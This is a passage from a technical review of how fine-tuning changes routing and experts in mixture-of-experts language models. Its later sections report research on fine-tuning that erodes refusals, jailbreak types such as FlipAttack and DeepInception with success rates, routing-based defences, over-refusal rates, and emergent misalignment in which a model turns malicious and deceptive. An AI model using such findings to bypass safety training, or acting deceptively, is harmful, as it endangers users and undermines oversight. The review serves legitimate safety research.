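Changing only the router accounts for 0.29 or 0.12 of the 0.84-point difference, depending on which model receives it. Changing all the other weights accounts for 0.55 to 0.72. The experts and attention layers therefore seem to contribute more than the router. But the differences are so small that they could be partly noise, and the team doesn't report repeated training runs.

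The results of Chai and colleagues don't really support their conclusion that the best performance requires a router and experts that have adapted to each other. If the two parts depended on each other, changing both should add more than the sum of the separate gains. Starting from the fixed version, the new router alone adds 0.29 points and the other new weights alone add 0.72, a total of 1.01, but changing both adds only 0.84.

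The two tuned models also selected very similar experts, with an average difference of only 7% in a token's top eight. Fine-tuning changed Moonlight's routes much more than this. If it also moved OLMoE's routes that far from the base model, the similarity between the tuned models would suggest that the same data moves routes in a consistent direction, but the team doesn't report how far they moved. The team also didn't put the base model's router into a tuned model, which would test more directly what fine-tuning does to routing.

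### The missing experiment

A full test would combine the base model's routes with the tuned experts, and the tuned model's routes with the base experts. No published study appears to have done this, and the closest alternatives each have an important limitation. Router-only training shows what new routes can achieve with the old experts, but ordinary fine-tuning may not find the same routes. Lee and colleagues kept routing close to the base model's during training, so the experts may have adapted to the restriction.

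The test is simplest for a model whose attention layers stayed frozen during fine-tuning, since only the routes and experts then differ. It has four combinations:

| | Base routes | Tuned routes |
|---|---|---|
| Base experts | Score before fine-tuning | High if rerouting explains the gain |
| Tuned experts | High if changes inside the experts explain the gain | Score after fine-tuning |

In the earlier four-expert example, fine-tuning raised the layer's output from 0.811 to 0.959. The tuned experts with the old route would give 0.936, and the old experts with the new route would give 0.840. About 84% of the change would therefore remain without rerouting. The corresponding figure for benchmark scores in a real model is unknown.

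Researchers would have to record the base model's expert selections and force the tuned model to use them, as in routing replay. Exchanging only the router matrices would not be enough, because the old routers would select different experts once their inputs had changed. Replaying the selections is easy when scoring fixed answers. For new answers, researchers could run both models together, using the base model to process each token the tuned model generates and supply the routes for the next step. If attention had also changed, there would be eight combinations to test instead of four.

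If neither mixed combination did well, the result would be harder to interpret. New specialisation would produce this result if an expert had learned a new function and the router had learned to send it the right tokens, but it could also occur because the tuned experts had never trained on the tokens they now receive. Lee and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they forced routes during training and then released them. As a control, researchers could change the same number of selections at random, choosing replacements close to the router's cutoff. If the base routes did no more damage than these random changes, the particular routes learned in fine-tuning would matter little.

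DeepSeek's released ESFT models would be a good place to start, because researchers could force the old routes without separating out the effects of attention or a new router. This would show how much of ESFT's gain depends on rerouting caused by the experts alone. To find out what a trained router adds, they would need to repeat the test on a model such as OLMoE after full fine-tuning.

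## Whether experts take on new roles: pruning, copying and adding experts

An expert that takes on a new role during fine-tuning should matter to a task it didn't serve before. Researchers can find out which experts a tuned model needs by pruning (deleting) some of them and measuring what the model can still do. To show that a role is new, they must also know whether the surviving experts served the task before tuning. Experts clearly can acquire new roles when a developer creates them as copies of one layer or adds one for a new domain. But no one appears to have shown that ordinary fine-tuning creates a new specialist in a model that started with distinct experts.

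### One expert left in each layer

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Specific Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, pruned a small language model during fine-tuning until each MoE layer had only one expert. Two of the model's 12 blocks had 32 experts each, and the router sent each token to one expert per block. The team divided fine-tuning into 32 equal windows. In each window, they added up each expert's gate weights, then deleted the experts whose share fell below a threshold. Halfway through fine-tuning, they kept only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, which processed every token from then on.

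The pruned model averaged 86.16 on the GLUE language-understanding benchmark, compared with 86.80 for the full MoE model and 85.32 for a dense one. The team says the pruned model keeps 99.3% of the benefits of the MoE design, but that figure is the ratio of the pruned model's total score to the full model's. The pruned model kept 0.84 points of the full model's 1.48-point advantage over the dense one, or 57%.

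It is unclear whether the surviving experts already served these tasks, because the team scored them only while the router and experts were training, when an early lead could have reinforced itself. The survivor also has to handle tokens that used to go to the other 31 experts, which seems to take time to learn. When the team deleted one expert per window, so that the last expert was alone for only the final window, the average fell to 84.63, below the dense model's. The survivor may therefore have taken on new work, but the attention layers and the ten ordinary feed-forward layers were also training and could have done much of the adapting.

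### A theorem that assumes reuse

Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Provably Effective Method for Pruning Experts in Fine-tuned Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, link an expert's importance to how much its part of the router changes. That part is a vector $w_s$, the row of the router's matrix that scores expert $s$. The team measures how much the vector's length changes over $T$ steps of fine-tuning:

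$$\Delta_s = \lVert w_s^{(T)} \rVert - \lVert w_s^{(0)} \rVert$$

They prove that, in a simplified model, one can delete the experts with the smallest $\Delta_s$ without losing test accuracy. The model has a single MoE layer that sorts inputs into two classes. In each input, exactly one token determines the class, and the irrelevant tokens are equally common in both classes. The router sends each expert the $l$ tokens that score highest for that expert, whereas most language models choose experts separately for each token.

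The proof depends on how often, before fine-tuning, an expert selected the class-determining token with a gate weight of at least $1/l$. If this probability was at least some constant, then after enough training the expert selects that token in every input of its class, and $\Delta_s$ exceeds $\tfrac{3}{2}\log l$. If the probability was only on the order of $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of possible tokens, it stays that low and $\Delta_s$ stays close to zero for large $d$. Intuitively, the class-determining token keeps moving the router vector in the same direction, while the effects of irrelevant tokens mostly cancel out.

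The theorem's conclusion that experts are reused therefore depends on its assumptions. Experts that were already useful become more specialised, and experts that ignored the relevant token continue to ignore it. The proof doesn't cover experts between these two extremes, or tasks for which no expert was useful at the start.

In the team's test on synthetic data, by contrast, the 20 experts started from small random weights instead of pretrained ones. A few ended up with much larger router vectors than the others, and the one examined most closely had learned to pick out the token that determines the class. These experts acquired their role during training, though some may have slightly favoured the right token by chance at the start.

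Chowdhury and colleagues also pruned large image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they could delete half of one model's experts and stay within 1% of the original accuracy, as long as they left one sensitive layer unpruned. With further fine-tuning after pruning, they could delete three-quarters. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the limit was 42%. Deleting experts at random sharply reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10.

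These results show that router change identifies experts the tuned classifier needs, but not how those experts became important. A large $\Delta_s$ could mean that fine-tuning strengthened a role the expert already had or gave it a new one. Counting how often the pretrained model sent the same images to each surviving expert would help distinguish these explanations.

### Pruning the model as it was before tuning

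Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues tested the same signal on language models in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (August 2026). They fine-tuned only the routers of the instruction-tuned Mixtral, using LoRA for 500 steps on general instructions. They then ranked each layer's experts by how much their router vectors had changed in length, discarded the LoRA weights, and deleted the lowest-ranked experts from the original model. The table gives the pruned models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, where the unpruned model scored 44.83%.

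| Experts deleted from each layer of eight | Smallest router change | Random choice | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.18% | 41.94% | 43.94% |
| 2 | 35.78% | 34.74% | 27.45% |
| 3 | 31.37% | 29.26% | 22.27% |
| 4 | 27.54% | 16.31% | 15.88% |

Here the surviving experts keep their original weights, so they already served the task before tuning. The result supports reuse, since the experts whose router vectors changed most seem to be ones the model already relied on. But repeated runs of the same setting differed by up to 2.2 points, so the method is clearly better than random choice only when half the experts are pruned. The design also can't detect new specialisation, because anything the model learned is discarded with the LoRA weights.

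Training more of the model made the ranking worse. With LoRA on every linear layer, the model with half its experts scored 24.42%. Janati and colleagues suggest that the model can then lower its loss by changing what the experts compute, which makes the router's changes a weaker guide to which experts matter.

They also kept experts whose router vectors had shrunk, although the theorem only concerns how much the vectors grow. A shorter vector could mean that the task uses the expert less than before. The team could test this by ranking the experts again with the sign of the change in length included, which would need no further training.

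In another test, they fully fine-tuned a Qwen1.5-MoE model with 20 experts per layer on math. Deleting ten experts per layer lowered its average score on 11 math benchmarks from 61.5% to 49.7%, compared with 39.1% when they deleted the experts with the smallest weights and 4.4% when they deleted random ones. This result would be more informative about new roles if it were clear which model they pruned. In their general description, they always prune the original checkpoint, but they label these results as coming from the fine-tuned model. The remaining experts could already do the math if they came from the original model, but may have learned some of it during fine-tuning if they came from the tuned one. Deleting the same experts from both checkpoints would give a direct comparison.

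It can also be hard to tell which experts served a task before tuning. Muzio, Sun and He (2024), in *SEER-MoE*, pruned Mixtral without fine-tuning, keeping the experts with the highest total router probability. Deleting a quarter of the experts lowered the MMLU score by 3.85 points when they kept the same experts for all 57 subjects, but by 7.90 points when they chose a separate set for each subject. The most-used experts for a subject were therefore not enough to answer its questions well. Noise may explain part of the difference, particularly if they measured usage on MMLU's validation set, which has only about 27 questions per subject.

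### Experts that start as copies

Upcycling turns a dense model into an MoE model by copying its feed-forward layers. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) typically replaced half of these layers with MoE layers of 32 experts. The router started with random weights. Every expert started as an exact copy of the original layer, so any difference between the experts must come from later training.

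At first, it makes no difference which copies process a token. If the gate weights sum to one and every expert computes the same function $f$, the layer's output is

$$\sum_i g_i f(h) = f(h)\sum_i g_i = f(h)$$

The router also gets no useful signal from the task, because the gradient formula given earlier for routing replay is zero when all the selected experts' outputs are the same. The copies begin to diverge only because the random router sends them different tokens. The load-balancing loss can change the routing at this point, but it doesn't indicate which expert suits which token.

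*Marco-MoE* (2026) argues that identical starting weights discourage specialisation. Adding a little random noise to the weights doesn't seem to solve the problem. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that it had little to no effect on performance, and that too much hurt it.

### How far the copies diverge

Experts copied from the same dense layer can remain very similar after fine-tuning. *DeRS* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined a vision-language model with four experts in every second block. Its developers had upcycled it from a dense model and fine-tuned it on about 665,000 examples. In the first and last MoE layers, each expert's weights had a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original layer and to the other experts.

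This measure can make real changes look negligible. An expert's weights can move at right angles to their original direction by up to 4.5% of their original length and still have a similarity of 0.999. That is much larger than the weight drift in the audio model trained with reinforcement learning.

A second experiment by Huang and colleagues is better evidence that the copies did not need to differ much. They trained a single shared feed-forward network in each MoE layer and gave each expert only a small set of additional weights. In three models, these additional weights totalled 0.26 to 1.11 million parameters, whereas ordinary upcycling adds 1.2 to 2.5 billion. The average scores were 57.7, 56.2 and 61.1, compared with 57.4, 56.5 and 60.8 for ordinary upcycling. The experts may still have had distinct roles, but any differences between them came from a very small part of their weights.

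Experts' outputs are a more direct measure than their weights, because a small change in weights can have a large effect on what an expert does. *Router Upcycling* (2025) reports that, in a model with eight experts, replacing the single router with several made the experts' outputs about 4% less similar in two of the last layers. This suggests that the router's design has a modest effect on how far copies diverge.

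*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports that the longer a dense model had trained, the more slowly further training improved its upcycled version. The paper suggests that the copied experts start close to the best weights for a dense model, which makes it harder for them to specialise. This explanation is inferred from the loss, not from measurements of the experts.

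Developers can also give experts different roles before joining them, by training each one separately on a domain such as Japanese, English or code. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) compares such experts with plain copies. The domain-trained experts had an early advantage, but later improved at about the same pace as the copies. Copies with some weights reset at random eventually overtook both. Wei and colleagues also found that the advantage of domain-trained experts shrinks with longer training, according to *Sparse Upcycling: Inference Inefficient Finetuning* (2024).

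Most of these upcycling experiments resemble continued pretraining more than fine-tuning. But Muennighoff and colleagues note that Qwen2 used upcycling and that Mixtral reportedly did too. If so, Mixtral's experts may have started as copies of the same network, and pruning results from Mixtral may not apply to models whose experts were different from the start.

### Adding an expert for each domain

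Developers can also add experts so that a model learns a new domain without losing its old abilities. In *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026) did this for law and biomedicine with the dense models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In each upcycled layer, they kept the original feed-forward network as a general expert and added one copy for each domain.

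They first trained only the routers, using 256 examples each of legal, biomedical and general text. The routers learned to send general text to the original network and to keep specialised text away from the wrong domain's expert. They then trained on each domain's 393,000 examples, updating only that domain's experts and the routers. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Method | Llama, biomedical | Llama, legal | Qwen, biomedical | Qwen, legal |
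|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.18 | 60.30 | 71.17 | 66.39 |
| Full fine-tuning of the dense model | 50.69 | 53.88 | 69.55 | 69.11 |
| Copied experts, all weights trained | 50.97 | 55.73 | 69.81 | 68.55 |
| One expert per domain, other weights frozen | 68.42 | 68.96 | 73.34 | 72.15 |

Adding experts did little to prevent forgetting when all the weights were trainable. Llama's average on ten general benchmarks fell from 67.79 to 52.77 with copied experts and to 51.60 with full fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues report that their own method retained general performance, which is plausible because the original network stays frozen and the router can still send general text to it. LoRAMoE, which freezes the original weights and trains adapters with a router, also avoided forgetting, with a general average of 67.92.

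The gap between the new method and full fine-tuning in Llama may be due as much to the training settings as to the added experts. Full fine-tuning lowered Llama's biomedical average by more than 15 points, even though the training data included biomedicine. Most of the legal gain came from one benchmark, CaseHOLD, where the new method raised Llama's score from 52.31 to 75.52. The other two legal scores rose by less than two points each, so the legal expert may have learned one type of question more than law in general.

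The added experts took on new roles, since each began as a copy of the general network and then learned from a single domain. The routers selected the right expert 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 43% to 70% without the initial router training. But the team assigned these roles using domain labels, much as ExpertCondenser assigns a role to its two permanent experts. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such labels, and the lower accuracy without router training suggests that a clean division between domains doesn't readily emerge.

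### What would show a new specialist

The existing evidence is compatible with new specialisation but doesn't establish it. For example, the gain on Cherokee translation in the DeepSeek experiment could also come from reusing what the experts already do. An expert that gets more tokens after reinforcement learning may be performing the same function more often.

To show that ordinary fine-tuning had created a specialist, researchers would have to compare what one expert contributes before and after. They could delete the expert from the base model, then from the tuned model, and measure how much the loss on correct answers rises each time. In a third test, they would put the expert's old weights back into the tuned model while holding every token's route fixed. The expected results differ:

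| Explanation | Delete from base model | Delete from tuned model | Restore old weights in tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Loss rises | Loss rises | Little change, unless tuning strengthened the role |
| Rerouting | Little change | Loss rises | Little change |
| New specialisation | Little change | Loss rises | Loss rises |

Loss is a better measure than accuracy because a base model whose accuracy is already close to zero can't get much worse. Even when measured by loss, deleting one expert may have little effect on the base model if other experts can do the same work. The researchers should therefore also delete small groups of experts and compare the results with those from deleting other experts that handle as many tokens.

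An ability that looks new after fine-tuning could be a weak one the expert already had. To check, researchers could force the base model to use the expert on the task's tokens and see whether the expert's output makes the correct answer more likely. If it does, fine-tuning has probably strengthened an existing ability. The clearest case of a new ability would be a task the base model could not have learned in pretraining, such as translating into an invented language, although the expert might still reuse general translation skills.

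Repeating the fine-tuning with the examples in a different order would provide further evidence. If a different expert took on the task in each run, the role probably would not come from pretraining. If the same expert took it on every time, the result would be ambiguous, because the pretrained router might have sent that expert the relevant tokens from the start.

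## Safety training and what later fine-tuning does to it

Developers train most public language models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data is harmless. In MoE models, refusals can largely disappear without any change to the experts' weights. The routing of harmful requests shifts at the same time, but it is not yet clear whether this shift causes the refusals to disappear.

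### Does refusal depend on particular experts?

Refusal seems to depend partly on particular experts. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which harmful requests consistently activated certain experts, and models refused less when those experts were unavailable. The paper calls these "safety-critical experts".

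Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that refusal in three open models had no single mechanism and was spread unevenly across the network. The refusal signals also differed from those in the routing, so mapping which experts harmful requests use would miss part of how a model refuses.

### Routing drift on harmful requests

Kim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests. Their work appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *SafeMoE*. At the last token of each harmful request, they compared the router's probabilities in the original safety-trained model, $p$, with those in the fine-tuned model, $q$. They define drift as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

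$$d = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Drift is zero when the routing probabilities are identical before and after fine-tuning, but it can be above zero even when tokens still go to the same experts. For example, if four experts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 afterwards, the drift is 0.10, but a top-2 router would select the same two experts.

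The team fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on two datasets. One contained 5,500 harmless instruction examples, and the other contained 5,000 dialogues to summarise and 500 harmful examples. They then measured harmfulness, the share of answers to harmful requests that another model classified as unsafe. Drift and harmfulness rose with both datasets, but more with the one that included harmful examples.

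The two datasets also contain different tasks, so the harmful examples may not account for the whole difference. A cleaner control would use the same dialogues without the harmful examples. But in a separate test on dialogue summaries, harmfulness rose sharply with the proportion of harmful examples, so they clearly have an effect.

Drift and harmfulness were strongly correlated during training. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because two quantities that both grow as training proceeds will correlate even if they have separate causes.

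Kim and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention layers, so the routers and experts kept their original weights. The models still lost most of their refusals, which shows that this loss doesn't require changes to expert weights. The altered attention layers may have caused the routers to send harmful requests to different experts, given the same experts different inputs, or both. When the team fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights instead, harmfulness reached 58%, close to the 62% with LoRA.

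### What a penalty on drift restores

To preserve refusals, the team penalised drift in the router's probabilities. At regular intervals during fine-tuning, they ran 100 harmful requests through the model and trained it to move these probabilities back towards their original values. The table shows harmfulness and usefulness. For the first three models, which trained on dialogues and harmful examples, usefulness is the summarisation score. For the other five, which trained only on harmful examples, it is accuracy on a general-knowledge test.

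| Model | Harmfulness before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty | Usefulness without / with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% | 49.3 / 48.9 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% | 50.4 / 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% | 52.0 / 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 84% | 7% | 77.5 / 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% | 89.1 / 88.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% | 80.7 / 81.4 |
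| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% | 89.5 / 89.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% | 66.5 / 78.4 |

The penalty was less effective when OLMoE trained on database queries, where it reduced harmfulness from 64% to 17%. It added about 2% to the training time and lowered task scores by at most one point. The drop in scores was small partly because the team chose the penalty's strength to keep it within about 1%.

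Kim and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound harmful. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested the penalty in a different setting and found that over-refusal rose from 17% to 22% in OLMoE and from 5% to 23% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The penalty may therefore have a drawback that the original tests missed.

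Kim and colleagues conclude that routing is central to safety in MoE models, but the penalty on routing changes may not preserve safety through the routing itself. With the routers frozen, the model could restore the old probabilities only by restoring the vectors that reach the routers. The 64 probabilities in each OLMoE layer sum to one, so matching them fixes 63 numbers per layer, or 1,008 across its 16 layers. Attention layers that reproduce all these numbers may also restore the information that marks a request as harmful, and later layers could use that information no matter which experts process the token.

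A useful control would penalise changes in 63 random directions of the same vectors. If that penalty preserved refusals equally well, routing would not be needed to explain the result.

### Repairing experts or retraining the router

Liang and colleagues instead wanted to teach models to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals. They call an expert "safety-critical" if successful jailbreaks activate it more often than plain versions of the same requests, which the model refuses. These experts are therefore involved when refusal fails, whereas Kim and colleagues use the same term for experts that support refusal.

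The method, RASA, alternates between two steps for three rounds. It first freezes the router and trains the selected experts to refuse jailbreaks. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to bring the average routing of jailbreaks closer to that of the plain requests.

The team also tested the two steps separately and together. Each table cell gives the share of jailbreaks that the model answered harmlessly, followed by its over-refusal rate. FlipAttack and DeepInception are types of jailbreak, and the team trained and tested each model on the type named in its column.

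| What the team trained | OLMoE, FlipAttack | OLMoE, DeepInception | Qwen3, DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% / 17% | 10% / 17% | 4% / 5% |
| Selected experts only | 100% / 24% | 90% / 14% | 100% / 19% |
| Router only | 18% / 17% | 8% / 10% | 6% / 7% |
| Both at the same time | 94% / 23% | 92% / 20% | 94% / 20% |
| Alternating (RASA) | 100% / 12% | 100% / 12% | 100% / 9% |

Alternating gave the best balance in all three cases. In four of the six combinations of two models and three jailbreak types, training only the experts led to 2 to 12 points more over-refusal than alternating. Liang and colleagues suggest that the changed experts alter the inputs to later routers, which then send harmless requests to experts that have learned to refuse.

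They also argue that training only the experts leaves other routes open to new jailbreaks, but their results don't show this. On jailbreak types that OLMoE hadn't trained on, training only the experts did between 6 points worse and 8 points better than alternating. After training on FlipAttack, Qwen3 answered 90% of DeepInception prompts harmlessly when only the experts were trained, compared with 50% when training alternated.

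Alternation doesn't reliably protect against new jailbreaks either. After training on FlipAttack, OLMoE answered only 18% of DeepInception prompts harmlessly. Training on all three jailbreak types raised the share of harmless answers to at least 98% on each, but over-refusal reached 24% in both models.

Training only the router to send jailbreaks along routes similar to those of refused requests failed, even on the type of jailbreak used in training. This objective rewards matching routes rather than refusing, and *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* shows that router training can change OLMoE's behaviour under a different objective. The failure therefore suggests only that similar routing isn't enough to make the model refuse jailbreaks.

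This result also makes it less likely that the drift penalty works through routing alone. Kim and colleagues preserved refusals by changing attention to pull routes back, while Liang and colleagues changed only the routers to pull routes towards those of refused requests, without success. The restored vectors may matter more than the routes. The comparison is indirect, though, since Liang and colleagues used jailbreaks and matched only average routes.

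### Were the selected experts special?

Training randomly chosen experts also produced high scores on the type of jailbreak used in training, but over-refusal was 22 to 72 points higher than with the selected experts. This suggests that the choice of experts matters, much as it did for some tasks in the DeepSeek experiment.

The difference could instead come from which layers were trained. In OLMoE, RASA selected 234 to 265 experts over all of training, and 86% to 96% of them were in the first four layers. Those layers contain only 256 experts, so RASA trained roughly 80% to 99% of the experts there. Choosing random experts from the same layers would be a fairer control.

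Liang and colleagues also restored the selected experts' original weights in the RASA model, which lowered the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. However, RASA had left most experts unchanged, so restoring random ones often did nothing, which makes the comparison less informative than it looks.

Moving the repaired experts into the original model raised the share of harmless answers from 10% to 74%. This shows that changing expert weights can produce much of the new refusal behaviour without retraining the router.

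### Putting the original routes back

Full fine-tuning also taught the models to refuse jailbreaks, but they refused many harmless requests too. Over-refusal reached 50% to 97% in Qwen3 and was higher in OLMoE. Liang and colleagues suspected that full fine-tuning sent jailbreaks to experts that already refused them instead of fixing the others.

To test this in OLMoE, they made the tuned models use the original model's routes while processing the prompt. This is close to one half of the missing experiment described earlier. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that the models answered harmlessly.

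| Jailbreak type | Original model | Full fine-tuning, own routes | Full fine-tuning, original routes | RASA, own routes | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

With its original routes restored, the fully fine-tuned model kept only 27% to 49% of its improvement. This is the most direct evidence so far that new routes can matter for what a model learns in fine-tuning. But the experiment had no control with random route changes, so some of the drop may come from the disruption of changing routes rather than from losing the new ones. Full fine-tuning had reduced the use of the vulnerable experts by only 15% to 18%, which seems too little for the model to have improved simply by bypassing them.

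RASA's small losses are weaker evidence than they appear. Measured by KL divergence, RASA moved the routing only about a fifth to a ninth as far from the original as full fine-tuning did, so restoring the original routes changed much less.

An attack designed to exploit the model's routing succeeded 12% of the time after RASA, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning and 85% on the original model. RASA remains vulnerable to attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation. Even a version modified for conversations gave harmless answers to only 45% to 55% of these attacks.

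These experiments concern refusals that a model *gains* through safety training. No published study appears to have restored a model's original routes after later fine-tuning weakened its refusals. Doing so would directly test whether rerouting caused the loss.

### How dense-model explanations differ

One leading explanation for why dense models lose refusals after fine-tuning is that safety training is shallow. Qi and colleagues, cited by Liang and colleagues, argue that it should reach beyond the first few tokens of an answer. If it doesn't, a small change at the start of an answer may be enough to turn a refusal into compliance. Another explanation is that safety training is a "wrapper" of the kind Jain and colleagues found, which further training can undo. Both explanations could hold without any change of experts. If rerouting causes the loss in MoE models, restoring the original routes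 should bring refusals back without retraining, and the loss should be smaller when the old and new experts compute similar things. If the dense explanations are sufficient, restoring the routes should help little. Rerouting and the dense explanations could both be partly right, because a change of route at the end of a request can affect the first token of the answer.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

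Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious advice and act deceptively on other subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. Harmless data can weaken refusals, but broad misbehaviour seems to depend on what the examples teach.

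Several findings suggest that emergent misalignment reuses something the model already had. OpenAI linked the behaviour in GPT-4o to an internal feature it calls a "misaligned persona". *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which different narrow datasets led to a shared internal representation of misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal vectors for the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Turner, Soligo and colleagues also observed emergent misalignment in models with only 0.5 billion parameters.

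There is little evidence on MoE models. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports experiments that fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. The sparser models showed less broad misbehaviour. But with only three models, the correlation between sparsity and misbehaviour would be negative about half the time by chance, and the models also differ in developer, training data and size.

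*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* covers two much larger MoE models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, alongside GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of either GPT model, so they can't serve as dense controls. No published study appears to have compared broad misbehaviour in dense and MoE models of similar size after the same narrow fine-tuning.

A dense control of similar size could match Qwen3-30B-A3B's total parameters, about 30 billion, or the roughly 3 billion it uses per token. The comparison would need one control of each size, ideally with similar pretraining. Researchers could also check whether the unrelated questions use the experts that changed most during fine-tuning. If sparsity contains the damage, the model should misbehave less on questions that use other experts. The choice of experts should make little difference if the damage spreads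 through attention and the vectors that all experts receive.

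## From 30-billion-parameter models to frontier systems

Most of the MoE models in these studies have between 7 and 47 billion parameters, but the largest open-weight models have more than a trillion. The larger models also have more experts and go through much longer post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a finished product. Some of these differences make fine-tuning more likely to reuse existing experts, while others leave more room for changed routing or new specialists.

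### How the models compare

The table compares five common research models with five larger ones. Most of the figures for the larger models come from their developers, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the *Kimi K3* model card and *K2-Horizon* (2026). *K2-Horizon* describes a family of fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, unrelated to Kimi K2.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Share of routed experts selected |
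|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 7B | 1B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7B | 2.4B | 64 | 6 | 2 | 9.4% |
| Moonlight | 16B | 3B | 64 | 6 | 2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B | 3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 6.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | 13B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B | 256 | 6 | 1 | 2.3% |
| K2-Horizon-375B-A23B | 375B | 23B | 192 | 8 | 1 | 4.2% |
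| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 896 | 16 | 2 | 1.8% |

Kimi K3 has 93 times as many parameters as Qwen3-30B-A3B, but uses only 35 times as many for each token.

Less is publicly known about closed models. *K2-Horizon* lists parameter counts for the open-weight models in its main comparison (753 billion for GLM-5.2, for example, with 40 billion active) but leaves them blank for GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI and Google have released smaller MoE models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, but their closed models may be built differently. Applying the findings in this field to GPT, Claude or Gemini therefore assumes that those models resemble open MoE models in the relevant ways.

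### Evidence from models above 200 billion parameters

Route changes don't seem to have consistently larger or smaller effects as models grow. In the prompt experiment by Caruzzo and colleagues, they disturbed the residual stream more in Qwen3-235B-A22B than in its 30-billion-parameter relative, but less in the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2 than in DeepSeek-V2-Lite (1.2% compared with 2.7% on the medical questions). Neither comparison involved fine-tuning.

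The K2-Horizon project offers indirect evidence about fine-tuning. Its team trained five copies of the 375-billion-parameter model with RL, each for a different area, then merged their weights into one model. The table shows scores on five benchmarks for the model before RL, the copy trained for each benchmark's kind of task, and the merged model.

| Benchmark | Before RL | Specialist copy | Merged model |
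|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (tool use) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |

The team merged the routed experts and routers one weight at a time. If several copies had changed a weight, the team averaged the changes, and if only one had, they kept its change in full. If RL had given the same expert a different new function in each copy, this averaging should have damaged some of those functions. The merged model's good scores are easier to explain if the changes were small or mostly affected different experts. That is consistent with reuse, but also with new specialists, because each copy could have developed its own in different experts.

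The team also examined how RL had changed the attention layers and shared experts. They used singular value decomposition, which describes a matrix by a set of directions and the amount it stretches a vector along each, called a singular value. Restoring the original singular values lost a median of only 1.4% of the change in weights, so almost all of the change was in the directions. However, a small random change would produce nearly the same figure. A square matrix with 6,144 rows, the model's width, has about 38 million entries but only 6,144 singular values, so a small random change would put about $1/\sqrt{6144}$ of its length, or 1.3%, into them. The result helps to justify the merging method but provides little evidence about whether RL reused existing structure.

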